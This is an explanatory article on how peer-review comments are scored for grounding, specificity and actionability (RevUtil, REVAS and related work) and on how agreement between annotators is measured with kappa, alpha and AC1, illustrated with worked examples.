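# Agreement between annotators on the specificity and actionability of review comments

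## What specificity, grounding and actionability labels are

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's paper, usually before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it, and write a report on its merits and weaknesses. The report consists largely of review comments, each of which makes one point in one or more sentences, usually a weakness, a question or a suggestion. Over the past few years, researchers in machine learning and language technology have begun to score each comment for its usefulness to the paper's authors. Grounding is how surely the authors can tell which part of the paper a comment addresses. Specificity is how precisely the comment says what is wrong or missing in that part. Actionability is how clearly it tells the authors what to do and how. A label is the score or category that an annotator, a person or a language model, gives a comment for one of these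 qualities.

*Write Reviews That Actually Help Authors*, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) website for a reviewing aid called REVAS, gives a draft and a revised comment on the same flaw. In the draft, the reviewer complains that "the evaluation is not convincing" and does not support the paper's claims. In the revision, the reviewer points to Table 3, notes a gain of only 0.4 points on a benchmark for chat models, and asks the authors to add significance testing. An annotator would mark the draft low because "the evaluation" may cover several tables and pages, "not convincing" names no defect, and the authors have to guess what would satisfy the reviewer. The revision would score well on grounding because it names a table, and on specificity because it gives the size of the gain and identifies the lack of significance testing. It would also score well on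 actionability, although a strict annotator might object that the reviewer never says which test to run.

These labels don't measure whether the reviewer is right. If the caption of Table 3 already reported a significance test, the revised comment would be wrong but still well grounded, specific and easy to act on.

The labels also do not measure importance. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) introduced RevUtil, a dataset of 1,430 review comments with human scores. Several later works have adopted its scales. One sample comment in the paper lists a typo in line 148, an undefined symbol and some unexplained colours in Figure 1. Both people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave it top marks for actionability, for grounding and specificity, and for overall helpfulness. Another sample comment objects that adding one method on top of others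 is not a significant contribution. It has the lowest mark on every scale, though an objection of this kind can get a paper rejected.

RevUtil has two further labels, verifiability and helpfulness. For verifiability, annotators first decide whether the comment contains a claim, which for Sadallah and colleagues includes opinions, requests for changes, evaluative judgements and inferences that go beyond the paper's stated facts. If it does, they score from 1 to 5 how well the reviewer backs the claim with reasoning, common knowledge in the field or references; if it does not, they enter an X. A high score does not mean that the claim is true. The example for a score of 4 is a comment that a statistical analysis "appears incorrect" because its p-values do not align with the usual thresholds for significance. A p-value on the wrong side of a threshold is not evidence of a faulty analysis, but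 the reviewer has given a reason, which is what the label measures. Helpfulness, also scored from 1 to 5, is the annotator's overall judgement of a comment's value to the authors. It is meant to combine the other labels, but Sadallah and colleagues give no formula for doing so.

### The RevUtil scales

Sadallah and colleagues ask annotators to make two decisions about actionability. An action is explicit if the reviewer states it directly and implicit if the reviewed paper's authors have to infer it. It is concrete if the authors know how to carry it out once they have identified it, and vague if they do not.

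| Score | Action in the comment | Example from Sadallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1, unactionable | None that the authors can make out | Using positional encodings for molecular graphs "is not new" |
| 2, borderline actionable | Implicit and vague | "It is not clear if this trend holds across different model architectures." |
| 3, somewhat actionable | Explicit but vague | "You should address the lack of technical novelty in this paper." |
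| 4, mostly actionable | Implicit but concrete | Other researchers compare their results with the relevant baselines X and Y |
| 5, highly actionable | Explicit and concrete | "What will happen if you use the evaluation metric X instead of Y?" |

Sadallah and colleagues give concreteness more weight than explicitness because, they reason, authors can often work out an unstated action but can do little with a vague one. A comment that contains an action starts at 2 and gains two points if the action is concrete and one if it is explicit. A passing mention that a standard baseline exists therefore scores higher (4) than an instruction to fix a lack of novelty (3). The example for the top score is a question. Sadallah and colleagues count a clarification question as explicit when it implies a direct action, but their definition of an implicit action also mentions questions that the authors need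 to address.

The second scale, "Grounding & Specificity", combines two of the qualities defined above into one number. Grounding can be full, weak or absent. A comment is fully grounded if the authors can tell exactly which part of the paper the reviewer means. The reviewer may name a section, table or figure, discuss something that occurs only once in the paper, or make a general remark whose target is clear. A comment is weakly grounded if the authors can make an educated guess from a hint.

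| Score | Grounding | Specificity | Example from Sadallah and colleagues, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Very low | The topic is popular, but the analysis is poor |
| 2 | Weak | Low | On many of the datasets the improvement over other approaches is marginal |
| 3 | Weak | High | Some figures need more precise captions that define every variable |
| 4 | Full | Low | In the results of Figure 7, one method seems out of place |
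| 5 | Full | High | The differences in Table 2 are so small that the reader cannot tell which methods work |

The same arithmetic applies here, with grounding weighted more heavily. A comment that points to Figure 7 but leaves the problem unclear gets a 4, while a comment that states exactly what the captions lack, without saying which captions, gets a 3. Sadallah and colleagues explain that grounding counts more because authors must find a passage before they can repair it. The scale has no separate level for a comment that describes a precise defect but gives no hint of its location. Annotators also cannot tell how specific a comment is from its score without knowing its grounding, since 3 and 5 both stand for a specific comment and 4 stands for an unspecific one.

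### Other scales under the same names

*ReAct* (Choudhary, Modani and Maurya, 2022) describes an older dataset with a much simpler actionability label. Annotators answered yes or no to whether a comment calls for action by the paper's authors. They also labelled each comment's type, such as agreement, suggestion, question or shortcoming. The actionability label was meant to help authors sort a long list of comments before writing a reply, and for that purpose it matters little whether the reviewer explains how to make a change. A remark that the paper would be more readable "if the results were more self-contained" counts as actionable. On the RevUtil scale it would probably score 2 or 3, because the authors learn what the reviewer would like but hardly anything about how to provide it. Sadallah and colleagues also tried yes/no labels in early rounds but dropped them as too coarse for what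 they wanted to measure.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RBTACT*, built a system that writes review comments and scored its output on separate five-point scales for actionability, specificity, groundedness, relevance and helpfulness. Some of these names overlap with RevUtil's but have different meanings. A comment scores 1 for specificity if it could apply to any paper, 3 if it refers to a section, figure, dataset or claim in broad terms, and 5 if it pinpoints passages or numbers and names the exact variables or metrics. Most of this falls under grounding in RevUtil. A comment scores 1 for groundedness if it is speculative, incorrect or contradicted by the paper, and 5 if it is strongly supported with exact numbers or identifiers from the paper. Groundedness therefore includes correctness, which no RevUtil label does, and scoring it requires the paper as well as the comment.

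The top score on their actionability scale is also harder to reach. A 5 requires a short plan with steps, locations in the paper, parameters or tests, and the outcome that would resolve the issue. RevUtil's example of a highly actionable comment, the question about metric X and metric Y, contains no such plan. By the scale's wording, it would fit best at 3, the level for a concrete but underspecified suggestion. An average actionability of 3.4 in one study and 3.8 in another therefore doesn't show which set of comments is better.

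The more recent *ActReview* (2026) includes a prompt in which a judge model, a language model that scores text against a written rubric, rates technical accuracy from 0 to 5, separately from actionability. The judge is instructed to give 0 only to comments that are fundamentally wrong, hallucinated or unresponsive, and to penalise suggestions that invent content the paper does not have. The two scores are not fully separate, because the general scoring guide describes a top-scoring comment as accurate, concrete, localised and directly actionable. A judge that follows the guide closely may give a clear instruction a lower actionability score because the instruction rests on an error.

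### What annotators score, and who they are

Choudhary and colleagues used individual sentences as their unit of annotation. They picked ten sentences of at least ten words from each of 125 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference, for a total of 1,250. Software can easily split a review into sentences, but reviewers often state a problem in one sentence and the remedy in the next, and an annotator who sees only the first won't know about the remedy.

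Sadallah and colleagues score the whole comment, which they regard as the smallest unit that still carries the necessary context. They took the weakness and discussion sections of some 60,000 reviews from machine-learning and language-technology venues and split them with a program that looks for line breaks, bullet points and numbering. This yielded about 207,000 comments, and 94 of the 100 checked by hand had sensible boundaries. The method works only where reviewers itemise their points, and it discards very short comments, very long ones and those that only correct typos, so RevUtil represents tidy reviews better than rambling ones. Wu and colleagues keep the reviewer's list where there is one and otherwise use a language model to divide the text into single concerns.

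The score for a whole review is usually an average of the scores for its individual points. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, use a language model to rewrite each review as a list of points, then average the scores of the points addressed to authors. Two comments scored 5 and 1 have the same average as two scored 3, even though the first pair includes advice the authors can use immediately. Sadallah and colleagues chose to score individual comments partly because a single review often mixes actionable and unactionable ones.

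The studies differ in their annotators as well as their units. Choudhary and colleagues had five crowd workers label each sentence, all with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Sadallah and colleagues recruited native English speakers who held or were studying for a doctorate in computer science or information technology. They tried out 48 of them and kept the two whose labels best matched a reference set agreed on by the study's first two authors. The study's main author was the third annotator. That procedure favours people who read the scales as their designers do, so it gives less evidence of how an ordinary reviewer or author would read them. All three annotators saw the comment without the paper. Wu and colleagues' raters had each completed at least two reviews for major machine-learning conferences, and they saw relevant parts of the paper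 as well as the comment.

A reviewed paper's authors are a second kind of annotator. They know the manuscript and are the readers to whom a comment needs to be clear, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Researchers can ask them for ratings or, as Wu and colleagues do, infer a judgement from whether their written reply reports a revision, promises one or defends the paper as it stands.

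Language models are the third kind and by far the cheapest. Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o label 10,000 further comments for each quality, then used those labels to train smaller models that can run on a university's own computers. Running models locally matters because many venues forbid reviewers to send confidential manuscripts to outside companies.

### What the labels are for

The most direct use of these labels is to advise reviewers before they submit. REVAS, which grew out of the RevUtil work, reads the weaknesses section of a draft review and flags the points that score poorly. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for a group of language-technology conferences, first offered it to reviewers in March 2026. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports that the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews for weak actionability,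 grounding and specificity, verifiability or helpfulness. Reviewers then edited their text, and the scores rose. Use was voluntary, and the tool had no part in decisions on papers.

The rise is weak evidence of better reviews, because REVAS itself produced the scores. A reviewer who rewrites a comment until the flag disappears will raise the score whether or not the change helps the authors, and the website invites reviewers to refine and re-run their drafts. ACL Rolling Review acknowledged the need for a wider evaluation and extended the trial to its May cycle, when it also planned to examine authors' complaints about their reviews. For that cycle, the developers added checks for ten of the seventeen poor reviewing habits listed in ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, such as faulting a method for being too simple. MBZUAI's site now lists tone instead of helpfulness among the scored qualities.

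Fast automatic scoring also lets researchers compare reviews across years. Kuznetsov and colleagues tested the common complaint that reviewing has got worse. They drew 1,000 reviews at random from almost every yearly round at ICLR, NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference) and ACL Rolling Review, and scored actionability and grounding with a small model that Sadallah and colleagues had trained on RevUtil labels. They also measured each review's length and counted its points, its requests and its explicit references to parts of the paper, then put all six measures on a common range and averaged them. The median composite score showed no consistent decline at any venue. On a sample of 100 reviews, the composite score had a rank correlation of 0.6 with overall quality ratings from an independent group of human judges, and of 0.5 to 0.8 with new ratings that the researchers collected.

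That result depends on the model's errors staying constant over time. Those errors may be sizeable. The model's averages were about 2.5 for actionability and 3 for grounding, whereas the human averages in RevUtil range from 3.45 to 4.44 for actionability and from 3.84 to 4.73 for grounding and specificity, depending on venue and year. The gap is an imprecise measure of bias because the two sets of comments differ and the RevUtil averages leave out comments on which all three annotators disagreed. A constant error would not affect the trend, but one that grew as reviewers changed their style, for instance by drafting with language models, could hide a real decline or produce a false one. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that reviewers could game the scores and advise against using them to detect bad reviews.

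A third use of the labels is to evaluate machine-written reviews. Sadallah and colleagues compared one human review and one GPT-4 review for each of 20 papers, with 95 human comments and 47 machine comments in total. Their trained model rated the human comments significantly higher on everything except helpfulness. When the study's first author scored the comments by hand, the human ones again scored higher, but no difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems. Later work still uses the scales. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, gives RevUtil's actionability and grounding definitions to a judge model, and *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) applies the actionability criteria to generated reviews. Any ambiguity in the original wording therefore carries over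 into these evaluations.

Scores for machine-written reviews can also be used for training. Sadallah and colleagues suggested that models trained on their data could supply rewards for systems that generate reviews. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) turns the grounding and specificity scale into criteria for a reward model, and *ActReview* uses rubric rewards to generate actionable reviews. Wu and colleagues instead train on pairs of comments, treating the one that led authors to revise more as the better comment.

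Reinforcement learning, the method behind most of these plans, trains a model by scoring its outputs. Here, the model receives a paper and writes a review comment. A judge model, or a reward model trained to predict human scores, gives the comment a single number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make comments with high rewards more probable. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several comments on the same paper and the algorithm compares their rewards. If four comments receive rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 3, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.71. This gives the comments "advantages" of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the last comment more likely and the first less likely, within limits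 that stop the model from changing too much at once. Only differences within the group matter, so the advantages would be the same if the judge scored all four comments a point too high, and the model would learn nothing from the comments if they all received the same score.

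## How agreement between annotators is measured

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of comments to which two annotators give the same label. It estimates how often a second annotator would confirm the first one's label. But annotators can agree often without paying attention to the comments. Vach and Gerke (2023) calculate in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that two people who label independently will agree on 50% of items if each says yes half the time, and on 82% if each says yes 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). An agreement of 82% on whether comments are grounded could therefore come from careful reading or from a shared habit of saying yes.

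### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now one of the most common measures of agreement between two annotators:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two annotators labelled independently, each keeping their own label frequencies. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals Pₑ, and negative when it is below Pₑ.

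Suppose two annotators mark 100 comments as grounded or not. Both say yes to 85 and no to 3, and they split on the other 12, each saying yes to 6 that the other rejects. They agree on 88% of the comments. Each says yes 91 times, so Pₑ is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.836, and kappa is about 0.27. Now suppose they both say yes to 44 comments in another set of 100, both say no to 44, and split the other 12 in the same way. Agreement is still 88%, but each annotator says yes 50 times, so Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.76.

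The drop makes more sense if one looks only at the comments called ungrounded. In the lopsided set, each annotator picks out 9 of these, and they have 3 in common. When one annotator says no, the other also says no 33% of the time, compared with 9% overall. In the balanced set, the other also says no 88% of the time, compared with 50% overall. When two annotators use a yes/no label equally often, kappa is exactly the increase over the overall rate divided by the largest possible increase. This gives (0.33 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.27 for the lopsided set and (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76 for the balanced set. Kappa measures how much better one can predict an annotator's label by knowing the other's label than by knowing only the overall frequencies.

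Kappa is also much less precise in the lopsided set. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.66, compared with 0.63 to 0.89 for the balanced set. The lopsided set's kappa depends heavily on the three comments that both annotators call ungrounded. If they had both called those three grounded, kappa would be −0.06, with agreement still at 88%. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures in language technology, James (2026) recommends reporting such intervals with every coefficient.

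### Scores on a five-point scale

Cohen's kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that allows partial credit. In quadratic-weighted kappa, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² pᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² pᵢ qⱼ

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares how far apart two annotators' scores for the same comment are with how far apart they would be if the annotators scored independently. The formula is κ = 1 − [Σ(i − j)²pᵢⱼ] / [Σ(i − j)²pᵢqⱼ], where the sums run over all pairs of scores i and j. The share of comments that the first annotator scores i and the second scores j is pᵢⱼ, while pᵢ and qⱼ are the overall shares of those scores for each annotator. A one-point difference has a weight of 1, a two-point difference 4, and a four-point difference 16. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt instead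 use weights between 0 and 1 for agreement, which gives the same result if the weights match.

Squaring the differences between ratings only makes sense if the steps on the scale are about equally large, and the steps on RevUtil's combined scale for grounding and specificity are not. Two annotators who give a comment 3 (weakly grounded but specific) and 4 (fully grounded but unspecific) disagree about both qualities, yet the penalty is only 1. If they give it 3 and 5 (fully grounded and specific), they disagree only about grounding, yet the penalty is 4. The actionability scale has a similar problem, since a 3 (explicit but vague) differs from a 4 (implicit but concrete) in both explicitness and concreteness.

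Researchers often report Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two annotators' rankings of the comments match. James warns that annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one annotator consistently scores higher than the other. For example, if one annotator gives the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often and the other always scores one point lower, Spearman's correlation is 1, although they never give the same score. Cohen's kappa is −0.23, while quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71 because a one-point gap is small relative to the spread of the scores.

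The importance of the gap depends on how the scores are used. Both annotators would choose the same comment as the best of four, but a conference's average score would drop by a point if the second annotator replaced the first. Kuznetsov and colleagues validated their automatic review scores with rank correlations, which can't show whether a model scores everything too low.

### More than two annotators

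Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators who assign categories. For a comment with m labels, of which nⱼ fall in category j, the agreement is the share of annotator pairs that match:

P = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

With five annotators, as in Choudhary and colleagues' dataset, a four-to-one split has an agreement of 0.6 and a three-to-two split has 0.4. Averaging over comments gives Pₒ. The expected agreement Pₑ is the sum of the squared category shares, computed from all annotators' labels, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Fleiss' kappa thus measures how much pairs of annotators from the group agree beyond what the group's overall label frequencies would produce. It ignores the order of the categories, so on a five-point scale it treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one, as unweighted Cohen's kappa does.

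Pooling the labels makes a small difference even with two annotators, for whom Fleiss' kappa reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's pi. If the first annotator had said yes and the second no in all 12 split cases above, the first would have 97 yes labels and the second 85. Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.27 to 0.30, because expected agreement is lower when annotators say yes at different rates, while Scott's pi would stay at 0.27. A habitual difference in strictness can therefore slightly raise Cohen's kappa, which is undesirable when the aim is for annotators to be interchangeable.

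Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same comment, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from all comments. The analyst chooses how to count a disagreement. For categories, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For scores, it can be the squared difference, which makes alpha resemble quadratic-weighted kappa. In each case, alpha measures how much closer labels on the same comment are than labels on any two comments. James equates alpha for two annotators and unordered categories with Cohen's kappa, but it is closer to Scott's pi because it pools the two annotators' labels. For the lopsided set of 100 comments, alpha is 0.271 and pi is 0.267.

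Alpha's main practical advantage is that annotators can skip comments. A comment with two of three possible labels still counts, while a comment with only one is dropped. This can hide a disagreement when a label is missing because of how the annotator judged the comment. RevUtil's annotators, for example, enter an X for verifiability when they find no claim in a comment. Suppose one annotator enters an X and the other two give the comment a 4. If an analyst treats the X as a missing label, the comment counts as perfect agreement, even though the annotators disagree about whether it contains a claim to verify.

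### Kappa and AC1 on skewed labels

High agreement with a low kappa is common and is known as the kappa paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the estimate of chance agreement.

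Gwet's alternative, AC1, rests on a different picture of chance. An annotator is certain, and right, about some items, and flips a fair coin for the others. Two annotators agree by chance if they give the same label and at least one of them has flipped a coin. Whenever a coin is involved, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators flip coins, so Gwet approximates it from the average share of yes labels, π, as 4π(1 − π). This is 1 when half the labels are yes and 0 when all the labels are the same. Half of it is the chance agreement:

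Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

AC1 then uses the same formula as kappa, which measures how often annotators agree after removing the agreement expected by chance. For the 100 comments, where 91% of the labels are yes, Pₑ is about 0.164 and AC1 is 0.86.

| Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44 | 12 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 85 | 3 | 12 | 88% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
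| 88 | 0 | 12 | 88% | −0.06 | 0.86 |

The same split between the coefficients appears in real data on review comments. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists from the physical, biological and health sciences judge 2,960 criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated and, if it was, rated its significance on three levels. If the criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the evidence given for it was sufficient. This judgment about evidence is close to RevUtil's verifiability, but none of the labels is specificity, grounding or actionability. A second scientist judged the 908 criticisms for 27 of the papers. The scientists received written guidelines but no training session.

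| Judgement | Comments | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (yes/no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Sufficient evidence (yes/no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists' agreement on evidence is their lowest when measured by kappa and their highest when measured by AC1. Kim and colleagues choose AC1 as their main coefficient because the labels are highly skewed. They conclude that judgements of correctness and evidence are largely stable, while judgements of significance are the most subjective.

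The published figures imply that both scientists found the evidence sufficient for about 505 of the 583 comments and insufficient for about 8, and that they disagreed on about 70. When one scientist found the evidence insufficient, the other agreed about 19% of the time, compared with a base rate of 7%. So if one scientist finds a criticism well supported, an author can expect another to agree, but the scientists agree much less about which criticisms are poorly supported.

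Kim and colleagues also report agreement separately for human and AI reviews, and the two differ widely in kappa but only slightly in AC1. On correctness, agreement was 84.7% for human-written comments and 87.6% for AI-written ones. AC1 was 0.81 and 0.84, while kappa was 0.12 and 0.47. Part of the gap in kappa comes from the somewhat higher share of "incorrect" labels on AI comments, about 14% against 10%. But when one scientist called a human comment incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time, compared with about 54% for AI comments.

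One argument for AC1 is that it follows percent agreement more closely than kappa does. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases for one disorder. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1 and AC1 from 0.757 to 1, and the study treats AC1's higher values as more reasonable. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), in which three evaluators rated the quality of 57 clinical trials, also favours AC1. Another argument is stability. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when more than two annotators gave yes/no labels.

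Vach and Gerke object that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. If both annotators say yes to a proportion π of items, 2π(1 − π) is the probability that they would *disagree* if they labelled independently. AC1 therefore rises as labels become more lopsided, which is when agreement is easiest to reach. Two annotators who ignore the comments and say yes at random 90% of the time have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two annotators who each say yes to 90% of items but never say no to the same one. They agree on 80%, the minimum possible, and AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11.

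Gwet claims that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke point out that he measures bias against a "true" value defined by his own coin-flipping model, which favors AC1. Kappa also depends on a model, in which annotators label every comment independently at their usual rates. *Multi-Label Agreement* notes that the word "chance" can obscure this dependence, since no one observes chance agreement separately from the data. Gwet rejects kappa's model because it treats all the labels as random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts his view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach for any measure when the subjects are very alike. On their view, a low kappa despite high agreement is not a paradox when nearly every comment is grounded, because the annotators have had little chance to show that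 they can tell grounded comments from ungrounded ones.

Kappa is more relevant for labels meant to separate good comments from bad. Annotators can reach an AC1 of 0.86 without ever identifying the same bad comment, as the last row of the first table shows. A low kappa on skewed labels is still ambiguous, because it may reflect poor judgement or too few bad comments to test the annotators on. Reporting the counts of joint yes, joint no and split labels would let readers distinguish these two cases.

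### The Landis and Koch bands

Papers often describe a coefficient in words, and most of those that do use the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists used a four-point scale to rate how likely it was that patients had multiple sclerosis.

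That example shows that these labels mean little without the details of the calculation. Calculated from the published counts, unweighted kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair". Quadratic-weighted kappa for the same diagnoses is 0.52 ("moderate") and 0.63 ("substantial"). Weighted kappa is higher because most of the neurologists' disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

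Kim and colleagues apply the bands to AC1 and describe agreement on evidence as almost perfect, although by kappa it is slight. Vach and Gerke argue against using the bands for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* raises the more basic difficulty that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.5 might be high enough for comparing the average actionability of two large sets of comments but far too low to justify telling a reviewer to rewrite a comment.

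### A coefficient belongs to a set of comments

An agreement coefficient such as kappa describes particular annotators using a rubric on particular comments, so it can change when the comments do. Researchers sometimes write as if it belonged to the rubric alone. A formula from Gwet's analysis shows the effect for two annotators who each label any comment correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it is grounded, and who make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of comments in any set. With the same annotators and rubric, kappa is 0.64 if half the comments are really grounded, 0.39 if 90% are, and 0.25 if 95% are. AC1 rises instead, from 0.64 with half the comments grounded to 0.74 with 90%.

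A kappa from a conference with mostly careful reviewers may be lower than one from a mixed collection, even if the annotators are equally good, because the comments vary less. Agreement coefficients on a five-point scale can also be lower when most comments score 4 or 5, because the annotators' errors stay the same size while the differences between comments shrink. Anyone using a published coefficient for a new purpose, such as scoring machine-written comments, needs to check that the new comments vary about as much as the old ones.

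Selecting comments by how well annotators agreed on them raises the agreement coefficient by construction. If three annotators score comments from 1 to 5 at random, all three scores will differ on 48% of the comments, exactly two will match on another 48%, and all three will match on 4%. Fleiss' kappa is 0, as it should be. If a researcher then discards every comment with three different scores because it has no majority label, the share of matching pairs of scores among the remaining comments rises from 20% to 38%. Fleiss' kappa rises to 0.23, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, and Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences also rises to 0.23.

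It can be reasonable to leave such comments out of a dataset, as Sadallah and colleagues did for RevUtil's averages, because the comments have no majority label. But a coefficient for the remaining comments doesn't measure how well annotators agree on new ones, because nobody knows in advance which new comments they will dispute. The rating procedure in Kim and colleagues' study also narrows the set, though less directly. Their coefficients for evidence cover only comments that both scientists had already judged correct and at least marginally significant, so they don't show whether scientists agree about the evidence for more contentious criticisms.

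### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between comments rather than measurement error. For quantitative scores, the usual estimate is an intraclass correlation. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic-weighted kappa equals one form of this correlation, apart from a term that shrinks to zero as the number of comments grows. Landis and Koch cite this result to justify interpreting kappa as a measure of reliability.

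Each score can be treated as the sum of three independent parts: the comment's own level, the annotator's usual leniency or harshness, and leftover error, with variances T, A and E. When two annotators score the same comment, its level cancels out, and their squared difference averages 2(A + E). When they score different comments, it averages 2(T + A + E). Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first average to the second, which equals T / (T + A + E), the comments' share of the total variance. This form of the intraclass correlation counts differences in leniency between annotators as error. Other forms leave A out, and would give a perfect 1 to two annotators if one always scores a point higher than the other.

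With only two categories the weights make no difference, so unweighted kappa has the same interpretation. The 0.12 for evidence means that, on those comments, about an eighth of the variation in a single scientist's labels reflects differences between comments that another scientist would also see. If the errors are random, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.35 for a reliability of 0.12 and 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5. Averaging several annotators' scores raises this limit.

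A major limitation of the calculation is that T includes everything about a comment that moves both annotators' scores in the same direction, even if it is unrelated to the quality they are supposed to judge. If both annotators give longer comments higher actionability scores, the resulting score differences count as real differences between comments and raise the reliability.

No agreement coefficient can establish validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. Two computer programs that score specificity by counting the numerals in a comment would agree on every comment, so kappa and alpha would both be 1. But they would give a high score to "Tables 2, 3 and 5 are hard to follow" and a zero to "the caption never defines the shaded region", although the second comment is much more specific. Human annotators who learn a rubric well can have a milder version of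 this problem. Wu and colleagues' specificity scale mostly measures what RevUtil calls grounding, and two teams could each reach a high kappa on "specificity" while measuring different things. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the annotation, such as whether authors can find the passage that a supposedly grounded comment refers to.

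## How far human annotators agree

Human annotators agree moderately well on actionability. Their agreement on grounding ranges from weak to fairly strong, depending on the study. The studies differ in their questions, annotators and agreement coefficients, so a higher number in one does not by itself mean better agreement than in another.

### Scores for single comments

In the study by Sadallah and colleagues, two selected recruits and the lead author scored all 1,430 RevUtil comments without the papers. They worked in batches of 100 to 200 to limit fatigue. Quadratic-weighted kappa, averaged over the three pairs of annotators, was 0.614 for actionability, 0.511 for helpfulness, 0.495 for verifiability, and 0.435 for grounding and specificity. So about 61% of the variation in one annotator's actionability scores reflects differences between comments that another of the three would also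 see, compared with about 44% for grounding and specificity.

Kappa varies most between annotator pairs on actionability, from 0.543 to 0.684. All of these values are higher than those for grounding and specificity, which range from 0.402 to 0.465. Kappa ranges from 0.441 to 0.557 for verifiability and from 0.461 to 0.538 for helpfulness.

The verifiability kappa of 0.495 leaves out comments marked as containing no claim, so it measures agreement only on how well claims are supported. The annotators rarely agreed on which comments contained no claim. Sadallah and colleagues measure this agreement with an F1 score, presumably for the no-claim label. The score is twice the number of comments that both annotators gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two used it. It is 0.40 for one pair but only 0.09 and 0.08 for the two pairs that include a third annotator, whose labels Sadallah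 and colleagues call divergent.

When Sadallah and colleagues drop the comments that received three different scores, kappa rises to 0.718 for actionability, 0.517 for grounding and specificity, 0.665 for verifiability and 0.664 for helpfulness. The gain grows with the share of comments dropped, from 0.08 for grounding and specificity (13% dropped) to 0.17 for verifiability (28% dropped). Dropping comments that annotators disagreed on raises kappa by itself, so the figures for all 1,430 comments are a better measure of how far annotators agree.

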